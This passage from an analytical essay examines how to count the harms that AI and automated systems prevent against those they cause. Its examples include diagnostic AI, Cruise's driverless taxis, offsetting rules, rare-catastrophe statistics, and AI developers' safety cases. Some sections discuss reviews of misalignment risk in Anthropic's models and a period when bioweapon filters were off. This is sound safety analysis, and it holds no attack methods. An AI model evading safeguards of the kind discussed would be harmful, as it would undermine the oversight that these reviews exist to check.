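A missed cancer leads to a review, which may conclude that the doctor would have found it without the AI, but a correct diagnosis rarely leads to one. The clinic would therefore learn of about eight patients whom the AI harmed and probably none of the 25 whom it helped. Lehner and Yeo also assume that the clinic suffers six times as much from a discovered miss as it gains from a discovered rescue. Counting only the diagnoses, the clinic's expected benefit per patient is 0.18 without AI and 0.40 with it. Including praise and blame reduces the benefit with AI to 0.15, so the clinic does better without a tool that clearly helps its patients. The result depends on the invented numbers, but the difference in discovery rates is realistic. Reviews of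 bad outcomes therefore understate prevention, whereas user surveys overstate it.

Running two systems side by side makes more of the prevented harms visible. Lehner and Yeo discuss software that predicts which prisoners would commit serious crimes if paroled. If a new program replaces an old one, the public will hear only about its mistakes, because a prisoner who stays inside can't commit the crime it predicted. If the parole board sees both programs' predictions, it will sometimes release a prisoner whom only the old program judged safe to release, and who then commits a serious crime. Penda's shadow mode worked similarly, by recording warnings that the clinician couldn't see.

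The Cruise case is only partly one of a vivid story outweighing good statistics. California's motor vehicle department also accused the company of misrepresenting information about the safety of its cars, so the department had reason to distrust Cruise's evidence as well as its taxis. The accident also exposed a defect that let a taxi drive on with a person underneath it, and the past crash rate could not show how often that would happen again. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software.

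### Whether benefits can offset harms

Even if the maker has measured both totals correctly and the benefit is larger, it still has to justify treating the people it saves as making up for the people it injures.

In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving issued rules that allow the licensing of automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. In that case, an unavoidable remaining risk is no reason to keep the cars off the road. Drug regulators reason similarly. In 2005, the makers of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, withdrew it after a few patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. The American regulator let it return in 2006, with restrictions and close monitoring, because it judged that the benefits outweighed the risk for patients with relapsing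 disease.

Other regulators set a limit on risk before weighing benefits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below that limit, companies must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the gain.

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. Suppose driverless taxis cut road deaths in a city of a million people from 60 a year to 30. But the taxis often fail to recognise wheelchairs, and deaths among the city's 10,000 wheelchair users rise from 0.6 a year to 2. The balance of risks is strongly positive, yet wheelchair users now face a 1 in 5,000 risk of dying on the road each year, which is twice the British limit and more than three times their old risk.

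Supporters of offsetting can say that banning the taxis would kill 30 people a year, who matter just as much although nobody knows their names. Opponents can say that wheelchair users would bear a new danger, without being asked, so that other people could be safer. Much depends on who bears the risk. A patient who takes natalizumab gets both the benefit and the danger and can refuse the drug, but a pedestrian can't opt out of a city's traffic. The German commission's rules for unavoidable accidents also recognise this difference. They forbid offsetting victims against one another and say that the people who create the risk must not sacrifice those who have no part in it.

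A maker can combine the approaches by keeping the harm to every group below the limit and then choosing the option with the best balance. Even someone who accepts offsetting in principle has a practical reason to set a limit. If the maker in the running example used its 575 reports as the benefit, its system could cause 300 harms and the maker could still claim a net gain of 275. Since the system actually prevented 100 harms, the result would be a net loss of 200. A limit on caused harms avoids this error because it doesn't use the benefit figure.

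### The next version

A measured benefit is evidence about the version people used, in the places where they used it. Cruise's 94% figure, for example, was for San Francisco. Experience with one version is a reasonable guide to the next when the update is small, and developers can argue that most updates are. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 differed only moderately from the model before it, so experience with the older model was a meaningful guide to the new one. Some updates are larger. According to thezvi, the jump from Opus 4.6 to a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was equal to several ordinary releases. The argument that METR reviewed covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it offers no assurance about Mythos Preview.

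A developer can limit the claim's scope so that it expires when, for example, the obstacle-detection software changes or the car goes on sale in a country with different roads. The developer can then run the new version in shadow mode or give it to a small random group first. The test has to measure the harm in question because a better overall score is not enough, as the interval cancer results for the newer version of Transpara showed.

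Reviews of a safety case need versions too. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the February argument, with an appendix on the differences, and promised another review if Anthropic's public report changed significantly.

### Rare catastrophes

We can learn little about a system's risk of causing a rare disaster from how often it prevents small harms. Suppose good trials have confirmed that a system prevents 50 deaths a year, but it also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that would kill a million people. On average it causes 100 deaths a year, twice as many as it prevents. Yet there is a 99% chance that the disaster would not happen in the first 100 years, during which the system would prevent 5,000 deaths.

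Everyday harms and catastrophic ones often have different causes, so success in preventing one kind doesn't show that a system will prevent the other. Automatic braking that prevents thousands of minor collisions doesn't protect against a faulty update that disables the brakes of a whole fleet, and a chatbot that gives good medical advice every day might still help someone make a weapon.

An absence of disasters does set an upper limit on their rate, but often a very high one. If the chance of a disaster in each exposure is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

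(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of the left side is about −np. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Lehner and Yeo mention that the study of Cruise's taxis found no deaths. It covered roughly a million driverless miles, so by what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper limit was about 3 deaths per million miles. American roads have about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so the record was compatible with a death rate nearly 240 times that of human drivers. Cruise would have needed about 240 million miles without a death to show, with the same confidence, that its rate was no higher than theirs.

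The exposures also have to be independent, and those of cars that run the same software often aren't. If the software misreads a new kind of road sign, every car in the fleet will misread it, however many miles they drove without incident before the sign appeared.

Aviation regulators require that a failure that would destroy an airliner be extremely improbable, which they usually take to mean about one per billion flight hours. Manufacturers cannot fly the three billion hours needed to show this directly, so engineers rely on backup systems, the measured failure rates of parts, and analysis of how failures spread.

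AI developers have no such failure rates. For novel biological weapons, thezvi reports that Anthropic multiplied three rough estimates: a 1% to 10% chance that a capable group attempts such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses or accidentally releases it. For one group, the result is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. For ten groups, it is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range he quotes. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, and thezvi thinks that several of the estimates are too low. Records of small harms prevented would not narrow that range.

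### What AI developers count

Developers of general-purpose AI say a lot about benefits but seldom count prevented harms. In February, Anthropic concluded that its continued work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. Its examples included discounts of 70% to 75% for nonprofits, research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, published safety methods and advice to policymakers. Some of these activities may well have prevented harm, but the benefits section has no estimate of how many harms they prevented or what would have happened without them. Anthropic wrote that it might have to rely more on the section if the risks from its models rose.

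The August edition reached the same conclusion from a longer list, which included the delayed release of Mythos Preview and support for safety legislation. thezvi sees some merit in the list but doubts that Anthropic can be objective about the result.

Anthropic separates marginal risk, the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose, from absolute risk, the risk there would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. The distinction matters because ten companies could each truthfully say that they add little risk while together posing a serious danger. Claims about benefits also need a stated comparator. If another company would have published a similar safety method a month later, the marginal benefit of publishing first is having such a method one month earlier.

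Anthropic's recommendations to the industry on catastrophic risks look like limits. According to thezvi's summary of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), developers should not significantly increase the risk of catastrophic harm from any user or from the theft of a model, and should not have models that are likely to cause such harm on their own. The summary includes no provision for weighing prevented harms against those risks. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly required safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI released a highly capable model.

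Government documents take a system's benefits into account in some provisions but not in others. The American standards agency NIST, in its 2023 framework for managing AI risk, asks organisations to document a system's potential benefits, but it also says that development and deployment should stop while catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage them. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must consider a system's likely benefits, among other factors, before adding a use to the high-risk list. But for the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents, and it gives no credit for prevented harms. Neither document provides a method for counting prevented harms.

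### When safeguards get the credit

An absence of incidents doesn't show that a developer's safeguards work, because there may have been little for them to stop. METR raised this problem in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined the claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

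The reason for a low incident rate matters because models become more capable. Suppose two companies each expect one serious incident every ten years. The first company's models can hardly cause an incident, and its safeguards do nothing. The second company's models would cause ten incidents a year, but its safeguards stop 99% of them. Each company has about a 90% chance of a year without an incident, so their records for that year will probably look identical. Now both release a model that would cause 100 incidents a year without safeguards. If each company's safeguards stop the same share of incidents as before, the first company can expect 100 incidents a year and the second can expect one.

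METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that this change may not be far off. The reviewers again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A mistake at Anthropic provides a partial test of one safeguard. The company runs filters, called classifiers, meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on some contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. According to thezvi, about 50,000 people took part. If those conversations led to no harm, the filters can't have been the reason.

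The lack of observed harm doesn't make the filters useless, because the contractors were there to give feedback on the models and probably none of them wanted a weapon. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 44 million for harm per conversation, but the conversations were not independent, and the rate among contractors is almost no evidence of the rate among terrorists. To learn what the filters prevent, researchers need to have skilled people try to get past them, and measure how much the model helps those people when the filters are off.

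### Evidence the public can't see

Outsiders can test a safety case only if they can see the evidence. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving in April 2026 and has since encouraged the rest of the EU to adopt it. Kirkham and Mannes (2026), in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, report that RDW won't publicly explain how it evaluated the system or why it considers the system safe. RDW told Reuters that publishing the details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails that Reuters obtained through a public-records request show that Tesla had pressed for secrecy since late 2024.

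RDW also said that it had not relied on Tesla's statistics, which researchers had criticised for faulty comparisons, and had done its own "extensive testing" on closed tracks and public roads. That is reassuring about the statistics and consistent with Tesla's statement that RDW helped to check its data, but RDW didn't specify how it measured safety in those tests. Track tests can show how a car responds to situations the testers chose, but not how often drivers will stop paying attention after months of use, or whether the software and its driver together crash less than the driver would alone. Nobody outside RDW can tell whether it had other evidence about this.

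Tesla has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs. But a regulator could keep the designs secret and still publish what it compared the system with, how many miles it tested, which results would have led it to refuse approval, and how close the system came to those results.

Secrecy is also a problem for independent reviewers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, but unlike readers of the Dutch decision, they know roughly what is missing. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review of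 misalignment, although it removed nothing.

### Grading four sentences

Developers can match their claims to the evidence they have. The table ranks four claims that the maker in the running example might write, from weakest to strongest.

| Sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Of 10,000 owners, 575 report that the system saved them from a crash." | The question, the response rate and how the maker chose the owners |
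| "The system acted in 460 of these events, and about 80 would have ended in a crash." | Logs of the events, and independent raters who judged them without reading the owners' accounts |
| "Cars with the system had half as many crashes as similar cars without it." | Crash or claims records for both groups, adjusted for drivers, places and mileage, with a margin of error |
| "The system prevents crashes, at least 66 a year for every 10,000 drivers." | A randomised trial or a sound natural experiment, on the current version, that also counts harm to people outside the car |

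The first sentence is true even if the system does nothing, so it belongs in a safety case only as a reason to investigate. The second counts rescues but omits the harms the system caused and the rescues nobody reported. The third compares two groups of cars, but careful buyers could explain part of the difference, as they probably did for Honda's LaneWatch.

The number in the fourth sentence needs the most care. Suppose the trial has 10,000 drivers in each group, with 200 crashes in the group without the system and 100 in the group with it. The difference is 100, with a 95% interval from about 66 to 134. The net benefit is a lower limit on the crashes prevented, so "at least 66" is defensible. Claiming "100" would require assuming monotonicity, meaning that the system never causes a crash that would not have happened without it. None of the four sentences shows that the system is safe, because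 a system that prevents 100 crashes might still exceed the limit for one group of people or carry a small chance of disaster.

### Near-miss reporting schemes

Reporting schemes could help a developer get from the first sentence to the second. The best-known model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) calls it the gold standard for voluntary schemes not run by a regulator. The aviation regulator pays attention to the reports, but NASA runs the scheme. People are more willing to admit mistakes to NASA because it doesn't regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity and offer some protection from liability.

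Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties has proposed a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive scheme for reporting AI near misses. Existing lists of AI incidents rely on media reports, and journalists mostly hear about harms that happened. Near-miss reports would also show how someone prevented a serious incident.

Wei and Heim warn against using one scheme both to learn from incidents and to punish companies for them, because people who fear a fine won't report. As of November 2025, they found compulsory reporting rules for general-purpose AI only in China, the EU, California and South Korea. The EU's rules cover serious incidents, which the AI Act defines as ones that led to harm. A regulator that receives only those reports, like the clinic in Lehner and Yeo's example, will learn about harms AI caused but not those it prevented.

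A near-miss reporting scheme for AI would have to record whether the system protected the person from harm or the person avoided a harm the system would have caused. Companies have an incentive to collect reports of the first kind and keep quiet about the second, so the scheme should accept confidential reports from their staff as well as from users. It should also record the software version and require the company to save the logs or the conversation as soon as a report arrives. Raters could then judge a random sample of the reports, and the safety case could use their judgments as evidence.

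Even a very good scheme can't supply the evidence for the third or fourth sentence, because its reports come only from people who had the system. The developer would still have to publish how much people use each version and set up a comparison group.
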